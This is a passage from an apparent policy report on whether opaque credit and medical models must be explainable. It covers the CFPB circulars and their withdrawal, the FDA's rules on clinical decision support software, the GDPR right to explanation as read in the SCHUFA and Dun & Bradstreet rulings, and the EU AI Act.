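The CFPB's Circular 2022-03 said that lenders couldn't use models whose reasons for denying credit they couldn't work out. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons applies whatever the technology, and a lender can't use its failure to understand its own model as a defence.

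In an endnote, the CFPB wrote that post hoc explanations only approximate the model, so a lender must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible with a less interpretable model. This is close to Rudin's argument against such explanations, and is the closest the CFPB came to mandating an architecture. The bureau didn't prohibit boosted trees or neural networks, but it told lenders not to use any model that prevented them from giving accurate reasons for denying credit. It didn't say how accurate an approximation has to be, which any lender using SHAP would need to know.

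The CFPB (2024) addressed vague reasons in Circular 2023-03, released in September 2023. Regulation B includes a sample letter with a checklist of common reasons, and lenders had been tempted to tick whichever was closest. The bureau warned that this wasn't enough if the closest reason was inaccurate. For example, if an algorithm refuses an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" probably isn't an adequate reason. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, it probably has to name the type of shop or give similar detail, because "purchasing history" is too broad.

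The bureau has since withdrawn both circulars. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists them among the 67 guidance documents that it withdrew on 12 May 2025 in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The bureau said it would now issue guidance only when this was necessary and reduced the compliance burden, and that it planned to cut its enforcement to what statutes require. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and promised that, during its review, it would not prioritise action against companies that departed from the withdrawn guidance.

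The duty survived because the circulars had never been binding. The requirement that reasons accurately describe the factors actually scored comes from the official commentary, which the bureau left in place, so a lender still can't defend a false reason by saying its model is complicated. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, points out that companies that ignore the law still risk private lawsuits. But lenders and courts no longer have the bureau's explicit position on post hoc explanations to rely on. Courts can still find the bureau's reasoning persuasive, but examiners have less reason to ask a lender how it checked those explanations.

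### The 2026 rule on discrimination

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, changed Regulation B's provisions on disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Disparate impact means that a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group, such as women or members of a racial minority. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises the same changes and doesn't mention credit-denial letters. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* criticises the rule but lists the notice provisions among the parts left unchanged.

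The old regulation allowed people to challenge a neutral practice because of its effects. The lender then had to show that the practice met a legitimate business need and that less unequal means couldn't reasonably meet it as well. This gave people building credit models a reason to try several and look for one that predicted defaults just as well but refused fewer members of a protected group. The bureau now holds that the Act prohibits a neutral practice only when a lender intentionally uses a neutral factor as a proxy for a characteristic such as race.

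This makes accurate reasons more valuable to anyone who suspects discrimination. Someone alleging discriminatory effects can compare refusal rates between groups without knowing how the model works. But to show that a lender deliberately used a shopping habit as a proxy for race, an applicant must first learn that the model used shopping habits, and the denial letter may be her only way to learn this. If the letter instead lists whichever correlated inputs SHAP ranked highest, she may never find out.

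The rule may not last. The National Fair Housing Alliance is suing in Washington to have it struck down, and two more organisations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Some claims based on effects remain available under other laws. Mortgage applicants can use the Fair Housing Act, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* that states keep their own rules. Massachusetts has already settled with a student lender over the lender's AI models.

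### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors also want to know whether a bank's models might lose it money, so a bank needs to understand its models even if it never refuses anyone credit. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced the supervisors' 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance treats complexity as a source of risk and calls for "effective challenge", which means critical review by experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. Reviewers should assess whether the model's design makes sense. For some models, the agencies suggest that using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind it, so a bank could check a model without using interpretability measures.

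The guidance is also a weak legal constraint. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it for that reason alone. The agencies can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also rescinds a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models and announces that the agencies will ask for information on how banks use AI.

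In *Managing explanations* (2025), the Financial Stability Institute, which advises supervisors worldwide, considered whether rules like these should be relaxed for opaque models. It acknowledged that explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable, and that banks may struggle to meet existing expectations with complex models. It suggested that supervisors could accept less explainability in return for better performance if the bank had adequate safeguards, such as close monitoring and human oversight. It also raised the possibility of tighter limits on the use of models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. This approach makes sense for a bank's own losses, because the bank eventually finds out how many of its borrowers default, but it helps Ana less, because her complaint is about the reason for a single refusal.

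### How lenders adapted

The easiest way to comply with the notice duty is to use a model that gives each input its own points. Both of the CFPB's comparisons rely on such points, so a lender with a scorecard or another additive model can find its reasons for a denial by subtraction. A lender with boosted trees needs a separate explanation method, staff to test it and some confidence that a court will accept the results. The duty therefore makes opaque models more expensive to use without forbidding them.

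Some companies have sought a compromise. FICO, which sells the best-known US credit score, has used machine learning to find patterns in credit data and then built those patterns into scorecards. Equifax, a credit bureau, developed a neural network in which each input can move the score in only one direction, partly so that the network could generate reasons for refusals. This constraint prevents a refusal letter from citing a late payment as a reason when an additional late payment would have raised the score.

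However, the constraint doesn't determine which reasons are the principal ones. The boosted trees that scored Ana 42 already satisfy it, since each worse detail either lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, but the reasons in her letter still depended on which applicant she was compared with. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), researchers at Wells Fargo found that identifying the reasons is straightforward for an additive model but difficult when inputs interact. They proposed calculating Shapley values against a single reference applicant, which makes the calculation manageable, but someone at the bank still has to choose that applicant.

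*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), by the non-profit research centre FinRegLab with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford, is the best-known test of whether explanation tools can meet lenders' duty to give reasons for denying credit. It evaluated tools from seven technology companies, along with open-source ones, on models that predicted credit card delinquency. One test changed the inputs that a tool had identified as reasons for a refusal and checked whether this lowered the predicted risk more than changing other inputs did.

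Some of the tools picked out inputs that mattered. None was best at everything, and the results depended on both the choice of tool and how people used it. These results are better than critics of post hoc explanations might expect, and they suggest that a careful lender can produce useful letters from a complex model. But an input can matter without being a principal reason for a denial, and the 2026 tests that compared LIME and SHAP with known answers still found many mistakes in their rankings.

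It is hard to say how much of the industry's caution comes from the duty to give reasons. Lenders had been using scorecards for more than a decade before Congress imposed it, and they have other reasons to keep them, since a small model is easier to check and less likely to fail when the economy changes. The Equifax and FICO examples suggest that the duty has influenced model design, but we can't observe how the same industry would have developed without it.

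The duty to explain a refusal gets lenders to give plausible reasons, but it does less to ensure that those reasons are true. Most people who are refused credit have something like a late payment or a high balance on their record, so they rarely question a letter that mentions these things. Ana can dispute a late payment that wasn't hers, but she can't tell whether the model would have refused her without it, and usually nobody else checks.

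Regulators could fix part of this without telling lenders which model to use. They could require lenders to state the comparison they used and to test on past applicants whether correcting the listed problems would have changed the decision. They could also require each letter to name at least one realistic change that would have led to approval. Under that rule, Ana's lender would have had to tell her about the combination of card balances and account age that both of its letters left out.

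## How does US medical device regulation treat opaque software?

US lenders must give refused applicants reasons whatever model they use, but medical software companies can sell opaque software if it first passes a regulator's review of its safety and effectiveness. If a doctor can review the basis of the software's recommendations, the company may be able to sell it without going to the regulator.

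The regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The choice comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which took some software for clinicians out of the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) explains the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from lab tests or body sensors.
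2. It works from medical information such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients is still a device.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Only the fourth criterion is about transparency, and many products already fail the first. A concept bottleneck network that reads knee X-rays would be a device because it analyses medical images, however clearly it listed "bone spurs" and "narrowed joint space". A company doesn't have to apply for the exemption. It decides for itself whether its software meets all four criteria and takes the risk that the FDA will later disagree.

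### What a doctor must be able to review

In 2022 the FDA recommended that companies give the doctor four kinds of information to satisfy the fourth criterion:

- the software's purpose, and which users and patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and why they matter
- how the company developed and tested the algorithm, including the method, the data and the results of clinical studies
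- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data

The agency wanted this information no matter how complex the software was, and even if its workings were a trade secret. But the guidance isn't binding, so a company could use another approach as long as it let a doctor review the basis of a recommendation.

One of the FDA's examples of acceptable software lists treatments for a patient with kidney failure. It identifies the practice guidelines it follows and describes how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria. A doctor can check each step against them.

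In another example, which fails, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The company told doctors that it had trained its algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. But it didn't adequately disclose which information the software used or which variables had most influenced the recommendation. It also left out details doctors needed to judge whether the results would apply to their own patients, such as the ethnicity and breast density of the people in the data.

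### Describing a model and understanding it

Suppose the mammogram company fixes all of this by listing the inputs, describing the data and publishing its test results. For each patient, it also names the most influential variables, which it finds by running SHAP on an opaque model. The software might now meet the fourth criterion, since the FDA included machine learning among the methods a company could summarise. But the agency didn't say whether a post hoc explanation was good enough.

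A doctor using this software would know what information it used and how often it had been right. Unlike with the kidney software, she couldn't follow how it got from her patient's record to its recommendation. The description would help her decide how far to trust the tool in general, but it wouldn't help her find a mistake in this patient's case.

A description of the data behind a model is still useful when the model is readable. A scorecard doesn't show whether its points are based on data from 50,000 patients or from 400 men at one hospital, and a doctor treating a young woman would need to know that.

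But the Cures Act requires software makers to intend that doctors review the basis for a recommendation and not rely primarily on the recommendation itself, so giving doctors a basis for trust isn't enough. A doctor who knows only that a model was right in 92% of past cases can decide whether to rely on it, but she has no reasoning to review. Reading how a company developed and validated a model therefore isn't enough to understand it. The 2022 guidance partly acknowledged this by adding that doctors would benefit from seeing how the logic applied to the individual patient.

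### The revision of January 2026

The FDA replaced its guidance on 6 January 2026 without first seeking public comment. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI, although the document doesn't specifically mention AI. The four criteria stayed the same because they are in the statute, but the FDA relaxed how it applies them.

The biggest change was for software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the agency worried about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. It thought doctors would accept a single answer more readily than one option on a list, so software that gave one specific answer failed the third criterion. The law firm Covington points out that developers then seemed to need to offer a list of options even when only one was clinically appropriate.

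The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option when only one is appropriate, if the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program can recommend one approved drug based on a patient's symptoms and history. Such software still fails the third criterion, so the agency could resume enforcement without any change in the law. It hasn't explained how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate.

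The change also affects risk scores. In 2022 the FDA treated any risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, which failed the third criterion. Software that ran a simple points card therefore couldn't use the exemption Congress had created for reviewable software.

*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), a lawyers' comparison of the two versions, reports that the agency has deleted this statement. The agency now gives examples of risk scores that it will not review, including one that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. But the software would need review if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours or used genetic variants with no established relevance.

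The FDA also wants less detail under the fourth criterion. It kept most of its 2022 list but now asks for a summary of the "general approach". The software's logic is only one example of what that summary could include. The FDA tells companies to put the information that matters most to the decision first and to avoid overloading doctors. The apartment-pricing experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give this advice some support, because people who saw a model's workings were sometimes worse at noticing its mistakes. But the change gives companies more room to decide what a doctor doesn't need to see.

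The FDA barely changed its position on software for urgent decisions. In 2022 it said that time-critical software failed both the third and fourth criteria, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation. The revision mostly moves this reasoning to the fourth criterion, but the software still counts as a device. Covington notes that the agency still hasn't said when a decision is time-critical.

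### A sepsis alarm that a nurse can check

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that hospitals want to catch early. A program to detect it might give a patient one point each for breathing faster than 22 times a minute, having a systolic blood pressure below 100 and being newly confused, and sound an alarm at two points. A patient who is breathing 24 times a minute and has a systolic pressure of 95, but isn't confused, scores two. The alarm sounds, and the nurse can check the score in her head.

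A second program uses a neural network to look for sepsis in the continuous signal from Tom's heart monitor. Nobody can say which features of the signal set off its alarm.

Both programs are devices. The network fails the first criterion because it analyses a signal. The points program may pass that criterion, since under the revised guidance vital signs taken at separate check-ups generally don't count as a pattern. But it is still a device because it sounds an alarm about an emergency. The FDA presumes that Tom's nurse doesn't have time to review the alarm, even though she can check it in seconds.

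The presumption seems wrong for a score this short, but a better argument supports the same result. Showing the points helps the nurse when the alarm sounds, but it does much less for a patient who has sepsis and scores only one, because nothing prompts the nurse to look. The FDA mentions this kind of mistake in its account of automation bias. With both designs, someone has to test the program on patients with and without sepsis to find out how many cases it misses.

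Things are different when there is no emergency.

| Software | Can a person follow it? | Treatment since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm based on three points | Yes | Device |
| Sepsis alarm based on a neural network and a heart monitor | No | Device |
| Points score for long-term heart risk | Yes | FDA doesn't enforce the device rules |
| Boosted trees for long-term heart risk, with the same inputs | No | Possibly the same, if the disclosures are good enough |

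The last row is uncertain. The FDA's example of a heart-risk score specifies inputs and a suitable time frame, but not a type of model, so an opaque one might qualify. But the agency wants recommendations to be based on well-understood and accepted sources, and Covington notes that it hasn't said how this applies to proprietary algorithms. In all four rows, the kind of data and the urgency of the decision matter more than whether anyone can understand the model.

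### Too strict or too loose

Most complaints about the 2022 guidance were that it was too strict. The law firm King & Spalding warned in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* that the agency might be adding hurdles that weren't in the statute, such as its narrow definition of medical information. The current chairman of the Senate health committee also criticized the guidance. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the disclosures under the fourth criterion were almost impossible to provide, partly because companies didn't know how much they could keep secret and still let a doctor confirm the result.

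These critics had a good case on single recommendations and risk scores. A doctor seems unlikely to benefit from a list padded with inappropriate treatments, and a risk score whose arithmetic she can check seems to belong under an exemption meant for software she can review. The critics' case on disclosure is weaker. If a company can't give a doctor enough information to review a recommendation without revealing its trade secrets, its software doesn't fit the exemption, but the company can still apply to have it authorised as a device.

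Since the revision, the main worry has been that the exemption is too loose. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the lighter disclosures but ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores that have not been properly validated can harm patients. The medical blog DocNotes (2026) accepts that clinicians should understand why software recommends something, but expects the quality of explanations to vary and automation bias to persist.

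The second worry seems more serious, because the exemption replaces testing with transparency. The FDA doesn't check whether an exempt program is accurate, or whether its explanation is good, before it goes on sale. Doctors are supposed to catch the mistakes, but the participants in the apartment experiments often didn't. Doctors know far more about patients than those participants knew about New York property, but they are also busier.

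Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Under his proposal, these models would be neither regulated like commercial devices nor left unregulated.

### How opaque devices get authorised

Many companies take the second route. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports that the FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, 76% of them in radiology. The agency doesn't classify the devices by transparency, but software that reads scans usually relies on large neural networks, so most of these devices are probably opaque.

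Mesko (2026) explains in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* that most of these devices came through the 510(k) process. This process requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. An opaque scan reader can therefore win clearance by matching an earlier opaque one. The company doesn't have to show that a transparent model would have done worse, whereas Rudin's proposed rule would require it to.

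The argument for allowing opaque devices, as in London's aspirin example, depends on testing that shows they work. Few AI devices have been through the kind of trial that would show this. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registers and medical journals for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Three had a study of outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital.

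Companies may still have tested the other devices. A company can test a scan reader on stored scans with known diagnoses, and such a test needn't appear in a trial register. The FDA says the devices on its list passed a focused review of their overall safety and effectiveness, which included whether the studies covered a suitable range of patients. A test on stored scans can show that software finds tumours, but not whether patients live longer when their doctors use it, because that also depends on what the doctors do with the results.

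### What the FDA asks makers of opaque devices to disclose

The FDA still wants makers of opaque devices to tell users about them. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it published with the Canadian and British regulators in June 2024, defines transparency as how clearly a company communicates appropriate information about a device. This information includes the device's purpose, performance, training data, known biases and gaps in the evidence. The regulators also want companies to share the model's logic, but only "when available" and easy to understand. A company with an opaque network can therefore follow the document's voluntary principles without explaining any individual result.

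Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 covers what companies should submit to the agency and how they should maintain an AI device once it is in use. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the main expectations are that developers describe the model's architecture, test it on representative groups of patients, address bias and monitor for declining performance after release. Developers can choose any architecture, as long as they describe it. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a priority for the next 12 months.

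The agency is considering a similar approach to generative AI, which no authorised device used as of September 2026. In August it issued a discussion paper on regulating devices that use the technology. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* reports that the paper proposes a competency assessment, in which companies would test their software on benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical use. The assessment resembles the licensing of surgeons, a comparison Konrad and colleagues use to argue against requiring transparency.

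### Transparency as an option

The Cures Act shows that a legislature can reward transparency without requiring it. A company can let doctors review its software's recommendations and face lighter regulation, or it can keep the software opaque and submit evidence that it works. This avoids a difficulty with Rudin's rule, because no official has to decide whether somebody could have built an equally good transparent model.

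But both sides of this bargain are weak in medical regulation. Software can qualify for the exemption with a general description of its model, although a readable model would tell the doctor more, and no official checks the description in advance. The review of opaque devices rarely involves evidence that they improve patients' outcomes. A legislature that copied the idea could reserve the exemption for models that are transparent by construction, and require basic accuracy tests for both exempt and reviewed models and outcome studies for opaque models whose mistakes could do serious harm.

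The idea would also be harder to apply to lending. A hospital can often check whether a scan reader was right by doing a biopsy or following the course of the disease. A lender can't check its refusals this way, so testing is a poorer substitute for transparency in lending. The fourth criterion also protects the doctor's ability to review a recommendation but doesn't give the patient a right to an explanation. An equivalent rule for credit would let the loan officer see how the model scored Ana but wouldn't entitle Ana to see it.

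## Does European law require a model that can be explained?

If Ana lived in Vienna, she could ask the lender how its model had used her data, and the lender would have to answer in terms she could understand. No EU law requires lenders to use a particular kind of model. But in 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that complexity doesn't excuse an organisation from explaining an automated decision, so a lender whose model nobody can explain might be unable to comply.

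### What the GDPR provides

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, but the article doesn't mention an explanation.

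Recital 71 of the GDPR says the safeguards for solely automated decisions should include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". One of its examples of such a decision is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs that set out the reasons for an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a duty by itself.

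Under Articles 13 to 15, an organisation that makes automated decisions of this kind must tell people so, and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. Article 15 lets the person request the same information later, so Ana could do this after she was refused.

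### The dispute over a right to explanation

Legal scholars disagreed about what these provisions required. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR required only a general account of how a system works, not an explanation of why it reached a particular decision.

They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the article on automated decisions, but legislators left it in the recital. They also argued that an Article 13 notice can only describe the system, because an organisation gives it before deciding anything. Article 15 uses the same words, so they read it the same way. On this view, Ana's lender would only have to tell her that its model considers card balances, late payments and account age.

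Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and should at least help her use her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation were separate, because someone who knows how a system works and what data went into it can usually work out why it produced a given result.

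That last point is true of Ana's scorecard but much less true of boosted trees, so their argument about the two kinds of explanation works best for models that are already transparent.

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that a right to an explanation probably wouldn't help much even if it existed. Most people don't have the time or expertise to use it, and an explanation of one decision rarely shows that a model treats a whole group unfairly. They put more hope in duties that don't depend on individual complaints, such as assessing a system's risks before using it.

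### When a score counts as a decision

Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies, which left a gap in the law. The agency could say it only calculated a number and the lender made the decision, while the lender could say it didn't know how the agency got that number.

The Court of Justice closed most of this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The duty to explain then falls on the agency, which knows how the model works.

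A lender that gives the score only a little weight is still outside the ruling, and the Court didn't set a threshold for "strongly".

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

SCHUFA decided who had to explain, but the Court of Justice of the EU did not decide what an explanation had to contain until *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient.

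CK asked how the agency had reached this result. It told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score indicating that she was a very good credit risk, which was inconsistent with the refusal. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, concluded that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged that conclusion in a Vienna court.

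The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should hand over. The expert said CK should get at least the data used for each factor, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. For a simple points model, this would have given CK something very like Ana's scorecard, with CK's own points marked on it. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule, covering the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the agency was telling the truth.

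The Court of Justice held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The agency had to describe, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used. If the real assessment differed from the one based on equal weighting, the agency had to explain the difference.

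The ruling went against Wachter and her co-authors, since the right covers the individual result and not only the system. The Court reasoned much as Selbst and Powles had, that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

But the Court didn't adopt the expert's list. It held that a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. So a lender couldn't comply by sending Ana the code for its boosted trees. A scorecard is also a formula, but its nine lines are short and clear, so a copy showing how many points Ana got for each input would probably be enough.

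The case also gives Edwards and Veale some support. CK won a final decision in 2019 but was still in court in 2025 over a contract for €10 a month. Few people would persist for that long, although the ruling should make later claims easier.

### Trade secrets go to a judge

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold more information. Under the ruling, a company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

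A consumer-law blog post, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), calls this a first step, since consumers still can't get the secret information directly. It could still matter a lot, because an Austrian judge could compare Dun & Bradstreet's explanation with the model itself, while an American applicant usually has no one to check whether the reasons in her letter are true.

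This procedure helps more with secrecy than with complexity. A judge who receives 500 trees won't follow them any better than Ana could. But an expert could test specific statements about the model by changing an applicant's data and running the model again.

### Could a lender comply with a model nobody can explain?

The Court requires an account of the principles actually applied, and complexity doesn't remove that duty. On a strict reading, a lender that can't work out how its model used Ana's data can't give this account, so it would have to stop using the model for solely automated decisions with significant effects. A LIME or SHAP explanation might not help, because it describes an approximation of the model, which is Rudin's objection to these methods. The CFPB took a similar position in a 2022 circular, but that was guidance the bureau could withdraw, whereas the Court's interpretation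 binds national courts.

The Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), fits this reading slightly better than the judgment does. According to the press release, a person must be able to understand which of her data the organisation used "and how they have been used". The matching sentence in the judgment covers only which data. The press release isn't binding, but the judgment's requirement to explain the procedure and principles has much the same effect.

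The permissive reading relies on two other passages. The Court repeated official guidance that an organisation doesn't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm or give a complex explanation of it. It added that, for profiling like CK's, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

This is a counterfactual explanation, which a lender can produce for any model it can rerun with different inputs. Ana's lender could truthfully tell her that its boosted trees would have approved her if she had been using 45% of her credit limit and her oldest account had been ten years old. Wachter and Mittelstadt themselves proposed such explanations in 2017, in a paper with Chris Russell titled "Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box".

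The permissive reading seems more likely to prevail, because the Court probably would not have suggested counterfactuals if it meant to rule out every model that needs them. But the Court has not had to decide the hardest case, in which a company argues that its model is too complicated to explain. Dun & Bradstreet argued instead that its method was secret, so the Court's remark about complexity didn't settle the dispute. The Court also offered counterfactuals only as an example of what a national court "could" accept.

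Even on the permissive reading, the ruling restricts what lenders can do. A lender may be breaking the law if it sends a list of reasons from LIME that misdescribes the model, because the list doesn't explain the principles actually applied. Lenders also have to keep a copy of the model that made the decision, because otherwise they couldn't produce a counterfactual after the model is retrained. France's Constitutional Council has gone further and restricted public authorities' use of algorithms that revise their own rules.

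The ruling may limit the number of inputs a model uses more than the type of model. The lender must concisely help Ana understand which of her data it used. This is easy with three inputs, but with 300 the lender would need to send either a very long letter or a summary that leaves things out. A lender could reduce this problem by using fewer inputs, even if it kept its boosted trees.

A lender could also try to avoid Article 22 by having a loan officer make the final decision. The SCHUFA ruling limits this tactic when the officer draws strongly on the score. The EU's new consumer credit directive limits it further. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, Article 18 gives borrowers a right to a clear explanation, including the logic of the processing and its effect on the decision. Borrowers keep this right even if a loan officer is involved. Member states must apply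 the directive's rules from 20 November 2026.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 13 of the AI Act is mainly for the organisation using the system, whereas the GDPR protects the person a decision affects. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users such as banks to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight.

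The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The FDA and its partner regulators similarly asked device makers to share a model's logic "when available". A developer could therefore sell a bank an opaque model if the bank's staff could interpret its scores well enough to use them properly. The staff would need to know, for example, what default rate a score of 42 implies and for which applicants the model is less reliable.

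Article 86 lets people like Ana ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It applies when an organisation makes a decision using the output of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

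Article 86 covers decisions that a loan officer makes with the help of a score, so it is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. But an explanation of the system's *role* needn't reveal much about how it works. The lender might tell Ana that it refuses everyone who scores below 80, that she scored 42, and that the officer found no reason to make an exception. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR and the credit directive may therefore matter more to borrowers, and Article 86 may be most useful to people such as job applicants whom a recruiter rejects with the help of a ranking.

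Neither article names a type of model. The Act classifies systems by purpose and borrows its method from EU product-safety law, in which legislators set general requirements and standards bodies work out the technical details. In 2026, several EU governments similarly objected to an article specifically about AI in the GDPR because the regulation applies to personal data whatever the technology, according to an explanatory note in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026).

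This leaves room for new designs, but nobody yet knows how much transparency is "sufficient". Developers that follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the matching requirements, but most of those standards don't exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. If a later standard set a strict test for how faithful explanations must be, it could rule out some opaque models without any change to the Act.

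### The position in December 2026

Article 13 of the AI Act doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply to listed uses such as credit scoring from August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The missing standards were one reason for the delay. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and only delayed the rules.

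The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, which suggests that it took effect on the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026. But the right covers only systems on the high-risk list, and the rules for those systems don't start until December 2027. A lender that received a request now could argue that the right hasn't begun, so Ana would do better to rely on the GDPR.

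Article 22 of the GDPR is still in force in its original form. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it in a separate package, also called the Digital Omnibus. The new version would have set out when organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of starting from a person's right not to be subject to them. It would also have let a lender treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a loan officer could have made it.

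The campaign group EDRi objected that this would weaken a key safeguard. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed signs in March that EU governments had dropped the change to the article's structure. The Council's April note confirms that the draft then kept the prohibition with limited exceptions, but a recital preserved the looser test of necessity. A lender could rely on the contract exception more easily, but would still have to let Ana contest the decision.

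The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February, and the two sides can then start negotiating a final text.

Changes to Article 15 could matter just as much, because the Court of Justice located the right to an explanation there. The Commission wants to let organisations refuse requests for access if people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the package would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. Under the Commission's wording, a company might argue that someone who wanted an explanation to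 prepare a discrimination claim was abusing the right, and she would have to win that argument before learning anything about the model.

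## Has any law excluded opaque systems outright?

The EU's rules on automated decisions probably allow a company to use an opaque model if it can explain the result. France, Germany and Idaho have stricter rules for some government systems, and American states review the formulas used to set many insurance prices. These rules exclude a system when it prevents a required check, but they differ on who must be able to check it and what they must be able to check. None of them bans neural networks or boosted trees by name.

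### France: an authority must control its own rules

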